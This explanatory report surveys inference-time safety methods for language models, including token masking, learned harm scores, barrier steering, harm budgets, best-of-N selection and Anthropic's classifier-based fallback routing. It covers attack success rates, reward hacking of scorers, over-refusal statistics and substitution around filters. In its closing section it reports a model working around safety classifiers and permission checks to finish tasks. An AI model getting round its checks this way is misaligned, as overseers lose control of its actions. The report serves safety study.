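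Masking even makes such substitutions more likely. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that writes AA, AB, BA or BB with equal probability. If AA is forbidden, the other three should each have probability 1/3, but masking gives AB 1/2 and leaves BA and BB at 1/4. All the probability of the forbidden text moves to the text that starts the same way. If a model has written half of a poison recipe when the mask blocks the name of an ingredient, the most likely allowed continuation may be a synonym, a misspelling or a chemical formula.

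They saw a version of this when they asked a small model to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a". With masking, the model wrote "brn" for "brain" and replaced some letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. The output satisfied the rule as programmed, but not as a reader would understand it. Their own method, which can go back several tokens after an error, produced a fluent summary without the letter.

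Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models can substitute other words for forbidden ones. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask to forbid both words and allow only ten alternatives, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". One model's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 85.8 percent, so it still conveyed the right judgment in most cases. They consider this promising for content filtering, since a model can remain useful without the forbidden words. But a model could convey forbidden information in the same way. The test made substitution easy by supplying the alternatives, though a model with its full vocabulary has many more to choose from.

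Adding synonyms, misspellings and translations to the list of forbidden tokens blocks more harmless text and still doesn't cover every way of expressing the same idea. A parser can check with certainty whether a text contains a certain word, but not whether it explains how to make a poison. Judging that requires a learned model, which can make mistakes.

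## Steering text with a learned harm score

Whether a sentence is harmful depends on the question and on the rest of the answer. "Mix the two liquids and seal the container" is harmless in a recipe for salad dressing but dangerous in instructions for a bomb. Because no parser can determine whether a text is harmful in context, safety methods for language models replace the certificate with a harm score, which is a learned model's estimate of how harmful a text is or will become.

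A dangerous recipe can open with several harmless sentences, so scoring only the text so far can detect harm too late. Several methods therefore train a model to predict from an unfinished answer how harmful the finished one will be, much as a robot's safety critic predicts failures.

### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network to estimate V(x), the probability that the base model will finish the text x safely. This is h from the previous section, with "safe" in place of "legal". The filter forbids every token v for which V(xv) is below a threshold c. Of all the distributions that obey this rule, it uses the one closest to the model's own, which is the familiar mask.

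Suppose c is 0.5 and the model is choosing among three tokens. The last column shows an alternative, controlled decoding, which multiplies each probability by e^(λV) before rescaling, here with λ = 2.

| Token | Model's probability | V | With the filter | With controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mix" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "should" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "could" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

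Unlike the filter, controlled decoding changes the relative probabilities of "should" and "could" even though both are acceptable, and it still picks "mix" more than a quarter of the time.

Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the software draws a few candidate tokens from the model and takes the first that passes the threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest score, so it can output a token that fails the threshold when the threshold is most needed.

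If V were exact and at least one token always passed the filter, the filter could never make a safe answer less likely, and the chance of a safe ending would stay at or above c throughout. Even then, with c = 0.9, up to one answer in ten could be harmful.

Einbinder and colleagues tested three open-weight models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, on three collections of prompts. In one comparison, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84 to 93.5 percent on HH-RLHF, from 76 to 93.5 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86 to 92.5 percent on BeaverTails. Controlled decoding reached 90.5, 79.5 and 88.5 percent. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other decoding methods or better, and used a comparable amount of computation. However, the same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the labels and the evaluation would both miss any kind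 of harm that it overlooks.

The filter also tolerated random errors in V fairly well, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. With noise twice as large as the normal variation in the score, 87.5 to 94.5 percent of answers were still harmless.

### Applying a barrier function to activations

A threshold on V constrains only the value of the score, whereas a barrier function also limits how fast the score falls. CBF-LLM, an earlier method, applies a barrier function to text. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) object in *Barrier Steering* that such text-level methods must solve an optimisation problem during decoding, which can slow the model considerably.

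Their own method, BarrierSteer, leaves the list of tokens alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for each token. Let s_t be the activations at layer 20 for the current token, and h(s) a learned barrier function that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. When h signals a violation, the software solves

minimise ‖u − (s_t − s_(t−1))‖² subject to ∇h(s_t)·u + αh(s_t) ≥ 0

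and replaces s_t with s_(t−1) + u. This is the same projection that kept the car from the wall, with the step from one token's activations to the next in place of the acceleration. A formula gives the solution directly, so the correction takes only 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on the small model Qwen2-1.5B. SaP, an earlier method that searches for the correction by gradient descent, takes 191 milliseconds.

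A larger α makes the correction stronger here, whereas for the car it made intervention later and weaker. The difference arises because BarrierSteer acts mainly when h is already negative, and the constraint then requires h to rise at a rate of at least α|h|.

Tran and colleagues trained the barrier on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks on language models, and evaluated it on 80 others. The first result in the table is the average success rate of nine known attacks. The second is the success rate of an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refuses. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

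| Model | Known attacks, before → after | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

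The near-zero rates for known attacks are less impressive than they look, because the barrier was trained on data from the same nine attack methods. The adaptive attack is a better test, and it still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. Qwen also lost almost half its accuracy on mathematics.

Separate barriers can be combined. Using one barrier for each of 14 risk categories reduced Qwen's share of harmful answers from 22.8 to 0.9 percent. A single barrier reduced it to 4.7 percent on average.

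BarrierSteer's proof is about the learned function h and assumes a simple local model of how activations change. It doesn't show that activations with positive h produce harmless text. The training labels are also crude because they mark every token in a harmful answer as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening sentence.

### Spending a harm budget

Harm can also build up over an answer, with no single sentence that a filter would reject. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, address this by giving each answer a harm budget d. A learned cost model assigns a cost C to each new piece of text. As in the toy problem with the damage cap, the remaining budget z becomes part of the state. It starts at d and changes at each step to

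z ← (z − C)/γ

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later costs. If we ignore the discount, a budget of 10 and three passages that cost 3, 4 and 5 leave 7, then 3, then −2. The third passage is over budget, so the model needs a less harmful one.

The objective is to write the most helpful answer on average, with an infinite penalty for any answer that uses up its budget. InferenceGuard, their practical system, approximates this with a search:

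1. The model writes 128 possible continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The software gives a large penalty to any continuation that has used up the budget or that a critic expects to do so later.
3. It keeps the best quarter, ranked by expected helpfulness, and extends them in the next round.
4. If no continuation is safe, it tries once more and blocks the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions.

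The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters and reads the model's activations. One output predicts whether any budget will remain at the end, and the other predicts how helpful the answer will be.

The 2025 version of *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (published in a journal in 2026) tested Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. An answer counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10. In the table, "budgeted search" is a plainer search with the same budget and number of continuations.

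| Model | Method | Safe answers | Average helpfulness score | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | No steering | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 s |
| Alpaca-7B | Budgeted search | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 s |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 s |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | No steering | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 s |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Budgeted search | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 s |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 s |

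On the safety-trained model, the simpler search achieved most of the improvement. On Alpaca, InferenceGuard was much safer but somewhat less helpful, and each answer took about 65 times as long as without steering. The same cost model guided the search and judged the results, so these figures show how well InferenceGuard satisfies that model, but are weaker evidence of what a human reader would consider safe.

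### What "almost surely safe" means

The title refers to a theorem about the infinite-penalty problem. If some policy has a finite expected cost in that problem, the best policy stays within the harm budget with probability one. A policy that gave over-budget answers with any positive probability would have an infinite expected cost, so it could not be the best.

The guarantee depends on three conditions:

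- "Safe" means within budget according to the given cost model. If that model assigns a poison recipe a cost of 2, the recipe is safe under the theorem.
- The penalty must be large enough. With a penalty of 100, a policy that goes over budget in 1 percent of its answers pays only 1 on average, and might gain more than that in helpfulness. The theorem holds in the limit, as the penalty grows without bound.
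- The policy must solve the problem exactly. InferenceGuard tries a limited number of continuations and relies on a critic that can be wrong, so the theorem does not cover its answers. About 9 percent of its answers from Alpaca were over budget.

The analysis also assumes that costs are never negative, but many average costs in the experiments were. With negative costs, harmless text can increase the remaining budget. An answer could combine polite advice with a cost of −5 and a passage with a cost of 12, for a total of 7, and stay within a budget of 10. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures, to future work.

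### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-N selection, a simpler way to steer a model, generates several complete answers and returns the one with the best score. It needs no access to the model's activations, but someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for less harm.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate this exchange rate from a harm budget. With r for a learned helpfulness score and c for a learned harm score, their objective is

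maximise E[r] − βD subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where D measures how far the answers depart from the base model's usual ones, β sets the weight of that departure, and τ is the budget. The solution favours answers with a high combined score r − λc, so λ is the price of harm.

Suppose one answer has r = 5 and c = 2, and another has r = 3 and c = −2. At λ = 0, the first scores higher, 5 to 3. At λ = 0.6, the second scores higher, 4.2 to 3.8.

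Raising λ can only lower the average harm under the ideal solution, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the budget. Chittepu and colleagues calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and, to be cautious, chose a value near the high end of the results. For each request, the model writes 20 answers and the software returns the one with the highest combined score. Writing and scoring these answers takes the most computation.

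The table shows the effect of tightening the budget for Llama-3.2-3B. The scale of the harm score is arbitrary, and lower values mean less harm.

| Budget τ | Calibrated λ | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

Near the lowest level of harm achievable with the base model's answers, even a small further reduction requires a large trade-off. No value of λ can reduce harm below that level, because selection can only return answers that the base model generates.

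The constraint applies only to the average, so it has the same weakness as expected-cost training. The calibration is exact only when choosing among complete answers, and Chittepu and colleagues call its use in token-by-token decoding a heuristic.

On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods, as rated by learned scorers. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model, did better still. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, the choice of λ made almost no difference. The researchers point out that this judge tends to merge the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. This explanation is plausible, but the learned scorers may also share errors, in which case selecting answers by score could raise the scores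 more than it improves the answers.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

Suppose someone asks for something so dangerous that all 16 candidate answers are harmful, and the harm score misses 5 percent of harmful texts, independently of one another. The chance that at least one candidate passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56 percent

With a single candidate, it would be 5 percent. As with a robot's backup policy, a longer search makes a refusal less likely even when refusing is right.

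Generating more candidates helps if some of them are safe. Suppose each candidate is safe with probability 10 percent, the score passes every safe text and 5 percent of harmful ones, and the system picks at random from those that pass, or refuses if none do. Going from 1 to 16 candidates raises the chance of a safe answer from 10 to 63 percent. It also raises the chance of a harmful answer from 4.5 to 28 percent, because the system refuses less often.

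Picking the highest-scoring answer instead of a random one that passes also favours answers that the score overrates, as it did for robots. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

A small model shows how quality can rise and then fall. Let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its true quality be u − u¹⁹. Quality then improves with the score up to about the 85th percentile and drops to zero at the very top, where the answers exploit flaws in the score. With N candidates, the average quality of the winner is

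N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 19)

| Candidates | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.15 |

The average score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would choose 100 candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem proves only that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. Quality may therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on the score, so developers have to measure how quality changes.

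Their remedy, called hedging, again relies less on the top score. One version chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. Another draws the number of candidates at random. An algorithm called HedgeTune then finds the setting at which true quality peaks, but it needs a sample of answers with both scores and true ratings. For harm, someone would have to supply reliable ratings of the texts that are hardest to judge.

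*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in best-of-N selection. It discusses the idea that answers unlike the scorer's training data cause the problem, and proposes pessimism as a remedy. The latent safety filter for robots similarly treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe.

Theoretical work suggests that even with a better harm score, a filter that has much less computing power than the model it checks cannot catch every harmful output, because the model could express harmful content in a form the filter cannot decode.

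### Refusing harmless requests

A filter can achieve a high safety rate by making the model useless. Ji and colleagues also tested ARGS, which chooses each token by combining the model's probability with a learned score. With the cost model providing that score, 98.4 percent of Beaver's answers were safe, but the average helpfulness score fell from 5.83 to 0.01. Many answers were very short, or garbled and cut off mid-sentence.

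With BarrierSteer, too, refusals of harmless requests rose from 28 to 77 percent as Tran and colleagues raised α from 0.001 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56 to 38 percent.

One cause of over-refusal is that harmless text can briefly look dangerous. In "how do I kill a Python process", the risk may jump at "kill" and fall two words later. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026) address this in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* by smoothing the risk signal over the whole sequence. They report better results than eight other methods, both against jailbreaks and on harmless requests. Smoothing could miss a short dangerous passage in a long harmless answer, because the passage raises the average only slightly.

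Value-filtered decoding limits unnecessary interventions directly. Suppose the base model would answer 900 of 1,000 requests safely and 100 harmfully, and the threshold c is 0.2. Any answer whose predicted safety drops below 0.2 has less than a one in five chance of ending safely, so on average at least four-fifths of these answers are harmful. There are only 100 harmful answers in total, so at most 25 safe ones can be among them. The filter therefore interferes with at most 25/900, or 2.8 percent, of the safe answers. If every prompt has the same probability p of a safe answer, the general limit is

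c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

A threshold of 0.5 raises the limit to 11 percent, and 0.8 raises it to 44 percent.

This calculation requires an exact V. For a learned estimate, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using safe answers held out of training, so that the filter intervenes on no more than a chosen share of them. With that limit, selective intervention addresses the concern about over-refusal well. The filtered answers also stayed closer to the base model's than those of the competing methods did.

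But the safety gains reported earlier came from settings that allowed interventions in many safe answers. The limit was 45 percent of safe answers on HH-RLHF, 65 percent on BeaverTails and 85 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gain was largest. An intervention may change only a word or two, so these are not refusal rates. Still, a developer who wants few interventions should expect a smaller improvement in safety.

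For models that developers can reach only through a paid service, *Safety Game* chooses among a few complete answers. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the most helpful choice that keeps overall risk below a set limit. Given the same risk estimates, this method keeps some safe and useful answers that a simple pass-or-fail filter would reject. If no answer qualifies, the system returns a safe default.

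## Handing flagged requests to a weaker model

A service can choose which model answers a request, rather than steering the answer as the model writes it. Classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous requests and outputs, monitor each conversation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable fallback model answers in place of the main one.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, hands flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which was the company's next most capable model at the time. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's launch announcement listed the topics that trigger the fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic did not at first tell users when another safeguard,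 for requests about building frontier language models, took effect.

### The path of a flagged request

A help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, explains what happens in the company's apps:

1. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that the user didn't type can cause a fallback.
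2. If no classifier fires, Fable answers. A classifier can still stop the answer partway through.
3. If one fires, the app runs the request again on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the model's name.
4. Opus has safety systems of its own, which may block the request too.

The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. This avoids the chattering that occurs with switching filters on robots, but after a false alarm the weaker model also answers later questions that no classifier would have flagged.

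According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the programming interface (API) blocks a flagged request and returns the reason, and developers who build on the model have to set up a fallback themselves. The model can also decline a request that no classifier has flagged. Anthropic says that the API reports both events as refusals, but also names the classifier responsible for a block.

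### Less able, but not proven safe

This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture's switch to a trusted controller. A robot's backup policy can be proved safe, but nobody has proved that Opus 4.8, another large language model, is safe. It receives the flagged requests because it would be less useful to an attacker than the stronger model.

The safety argument therefore rests on the weaker model's limited ability. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers kept routing the work to Opus 4.8. If the classifiers catch a dangerous request, the attacker should get no more help than Opus 4.8 already gives, though that could still be some help.

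The evidence that the classifiers catch dangerous requests also comes from testing. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards one in a short test. Because these were deliberate searches for jailbreaks, they don't measure how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests.

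The closest thing to full braking is a refusal, which is always available and gives an attacker nothing. A fallback is a milder correction, and a small calculation shows when it makes sense. Suppose the answers have these values:

| Who answers | Harmless request | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1 | −100 |
| Fallback model | 0.9 | −20 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous. Handing it to the fallback model is better than letting the main model answer if

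0.1 × (1 − p) < 80p

which is true when p is above about 0.12 percent. Refusing becomes better than handing it over at about 4.3 percent. Without a fallback model, the service should start refusing at about 1 percent.

With these invented values, a fallback lets the service intervene at about an eighth of the risk needed to justify a refusal, because a false alarm does a user so little harm. Even an ideal system would hand over many requests that are more than 95 percent likely to be harmless. Clearly dangerous requests should still be refused, so the arrangement also relies on the fallback model's own safeguards.

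### Choosing to have many false alarms

Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this caution as a safety margin, meaning that the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

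The false alarms were unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist could get a false alarm on nearly every request, while a programmer might never see one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch the day after the launch. Fable answered it normally a day later.

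Anthropic started with such a broad classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the meantime, people working in other fields could use the model. Starting broad and narrowing later is reasonable, because an overly broad classifier mostly lowers the quality of some users' answers, whereas an overly narrow one could miss a catastrophic request.

False alarms did not fall steadily. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, its new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

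Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to the biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Fable still handed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and dangerous uses). Fewer fallbacks are an improvement only if the classifier still misses few of these requests, and the announcement does not include a figure for how many it misses.

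### The arrangement in December 2026

The current version is Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still one model with different safeguards. Organisations doing legitimate security or biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos.

Some Opus models now also hand over flagged requests. The table draws on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and a second help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

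| Model the user chose | Flagged cybersecurity requests go to | Flagged biology requests go to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, so a biologist whose harmless request is flagged by mistake now gets a better answer. A dangerous request that reaches Opus 5 may also get more help. Anthropic considers this acceptable because Opus 5 is weaker than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry Anthropic most. As the main models improve, a developer has to keep deciding how capable the fallback model may become. Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 was too capable in biology to serve as a fallback, so Opus 5.5 has its own fallback.

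The service blocks flagged attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5 instead of sending them to another model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, says that the model's updated cybersecurity safeguards also produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 could also look for vulnerabilities in source code.

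### What evaluators measured

Independent testers had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the whole service. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent counts sessions of ordinary use rather than test questions, so the two figures are compatible.

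Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable both with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused and with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a broad set of work tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Leaving out Opus's fallback answers hardly affects scores for general work, but on GPQA Diamond it moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. The gap of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. Fable therefore refused at least that share, and it answered at least 89 percent of the remaining questions correctly. The lower score is a fair measure for a developer who hasn't set up a fallback, but a poor measure of how well Fable understands science.

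Agents' Last Exam tests models on long autonomous tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed itself. When the safeguards diverted some or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 percent.

The two groups contain different tasks, so the 5.2-point gap doesn't show how much each switch lowers the chance of success. The classifiers mainly diverted scientific work, which may be harder or easier than the rest. If Fable would also have passed 17.6 percent of the diverted tasks, switching had no effect on the pass rate. If it would have passed 30 percent, switching lowered the pass rate by more than 12 points. Opus sometimes took over in the middle of a task, so the 17.6 percent figure doesn't measure Opus's performance alone.

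The article's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks and passed 22.0 percent overall. With 35 percent of tasks diverted, the overall pass rate would be

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 ≈ 21.0 percent

An overall rate of 22.0 percent is consistent with about 15 percent of tasks being diverted, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

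A better comparison gives the same tasks to the same model with and without the safeguards. Outsiders couldn't do this in June because Mythos 5 wasn't public. Anthropic has since published one such comparison for the newer version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with the safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent without them. The safeguards made little difference on this test, but they could lower scores more on tests with more virology or toxicology.

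Evaluators also need to know which model produced each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs for it. Inspect, an evaluation tool from UK AISI, now automatically records which model produced each answer.

### A safeguard that users could not see

The original safeguard for frontier model development would have made this record-keeping impossible, because users would not have been told when it was applied. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the first version of the system card, in which the safeguard covered requests such as designing chips for machine learning or building the software that trains a large model. Fable would still answer these requests, but the service would make it less effective by changing the prompt, shifting the model's activations or adding a small set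 of specially trained weights.

Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore those terms.

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters. He objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without warning, which he called "categorically misaligned". He could no longer trust Fable for his own work building models, and he thought the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety. Other critics worried that academic researchers would be unable to test the model properly.

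Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out a conflict with Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The constitution says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic could train the model to follow this rule and then break the rule through the software around the model.

Anthropic reversed its decision the day after the launch. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

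### What a visible correction gives away

Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, using the notices to learn which requests are flagged. The classifier for a visible safeguard therefore has to withstand repeated probing, and it takes time to build one that does. A hidden safeguard reveals less, so Anthropic could apply it to a narrower set of requests, release it sooner and expect very few false alarms.

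That is an advantage, but the number of false alarms matters less than the harm they do. An engineer who sees a fallback notice can check the answer more carefully or use another model. If the safeguard is hidden, the engineer might spend a week on a poor design, believing it is the best Fable can do. If a visible false alarm wastes a minute and a hidden one wastes a 40-hour week, hidden ones must be 2,400 times rarer to do the same total harm.

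Hidden false alarms are also harder to correct. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken fallbacks and uses the reports to improve its classifiers, but users can't report fallbacks they don't notice. Outsiders couldn't check the claim that false alarms were rare, either.

Forethought is more concerned that a company could later use hidden changes to make a model favour a government or mislead a particular group of users. The company could switch these changes on and off quickly, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out if only a few people were affected. Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed changes of this kind and publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service behaves, including everything around the model.

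A service can disclose a correction without revealing everything about its classifier. Fable's API names the category that caused a block, so an honest developer knows what happened. If it also returned the classifier's score, an attacker could see whether each new attempt was getting closer to the threshold.

### Screening and routing at other companies

Blocking a flagged request is simpler than handing it to a fallback model. Ramnauth and colleagues describe two widely used classifiers, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort requests and answers into categories such as self-harm and hate speech so that a service can flag or block them. Their coverage depends on the categories the developers chose and the examples they labelled, so they can miss subtle harm or harm in less common languages.

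OpenAI gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its models with strong cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos is similar.

OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A weaker model would be a poor replacement here because someone in distress needs a more careful answer. The right fallback depends on whether the danger comes from what the main model can do or from how it might behave.

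### Rules for the actions of software agents

Language models increasingly act as agents that run programs, send messages and change files. They do this through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A tool call is easier to check than an essay because it specifies the action and its target.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. For an agent that manages files, a rule could say:

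- **Trigger:** the agent is about to run a command.
- **Condition:** the command would delete something outside the project folder.
- **Response:** ask the user first.

The system can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or make the model reconsider. The check happens before the action, as in a robot's safety filter, and takes only milliseconds.

In tests, the rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. They also kept automated vehicles within traffic laws in every scenario. However, like a list of forbidden words, the rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated.

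Writing the rules takes expertise, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write them. For the household robots, about 96 percent of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 percent of hazardous actions. The model's rules also identified 87 percent of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. A person should therefore review generated rules, mainly to look for missing ones.

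Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off between how many situations a guardrail covers and how strongly it enforces its limits. Fable's classifiers cover many situations but enforce their limits weakly, while AgentSpec's rules enforce theirs strongly within a narrow scope. An agent can use both, with a classifier to judge what the user is asking for and rules to limit what the agent can change.

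The rules also have to run where the agent can't alter them. Like the delivery robot with its button, an agent that can switch off its checks may do so simply because they obstruct its task. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, but that could still mean up to 100 in every million.
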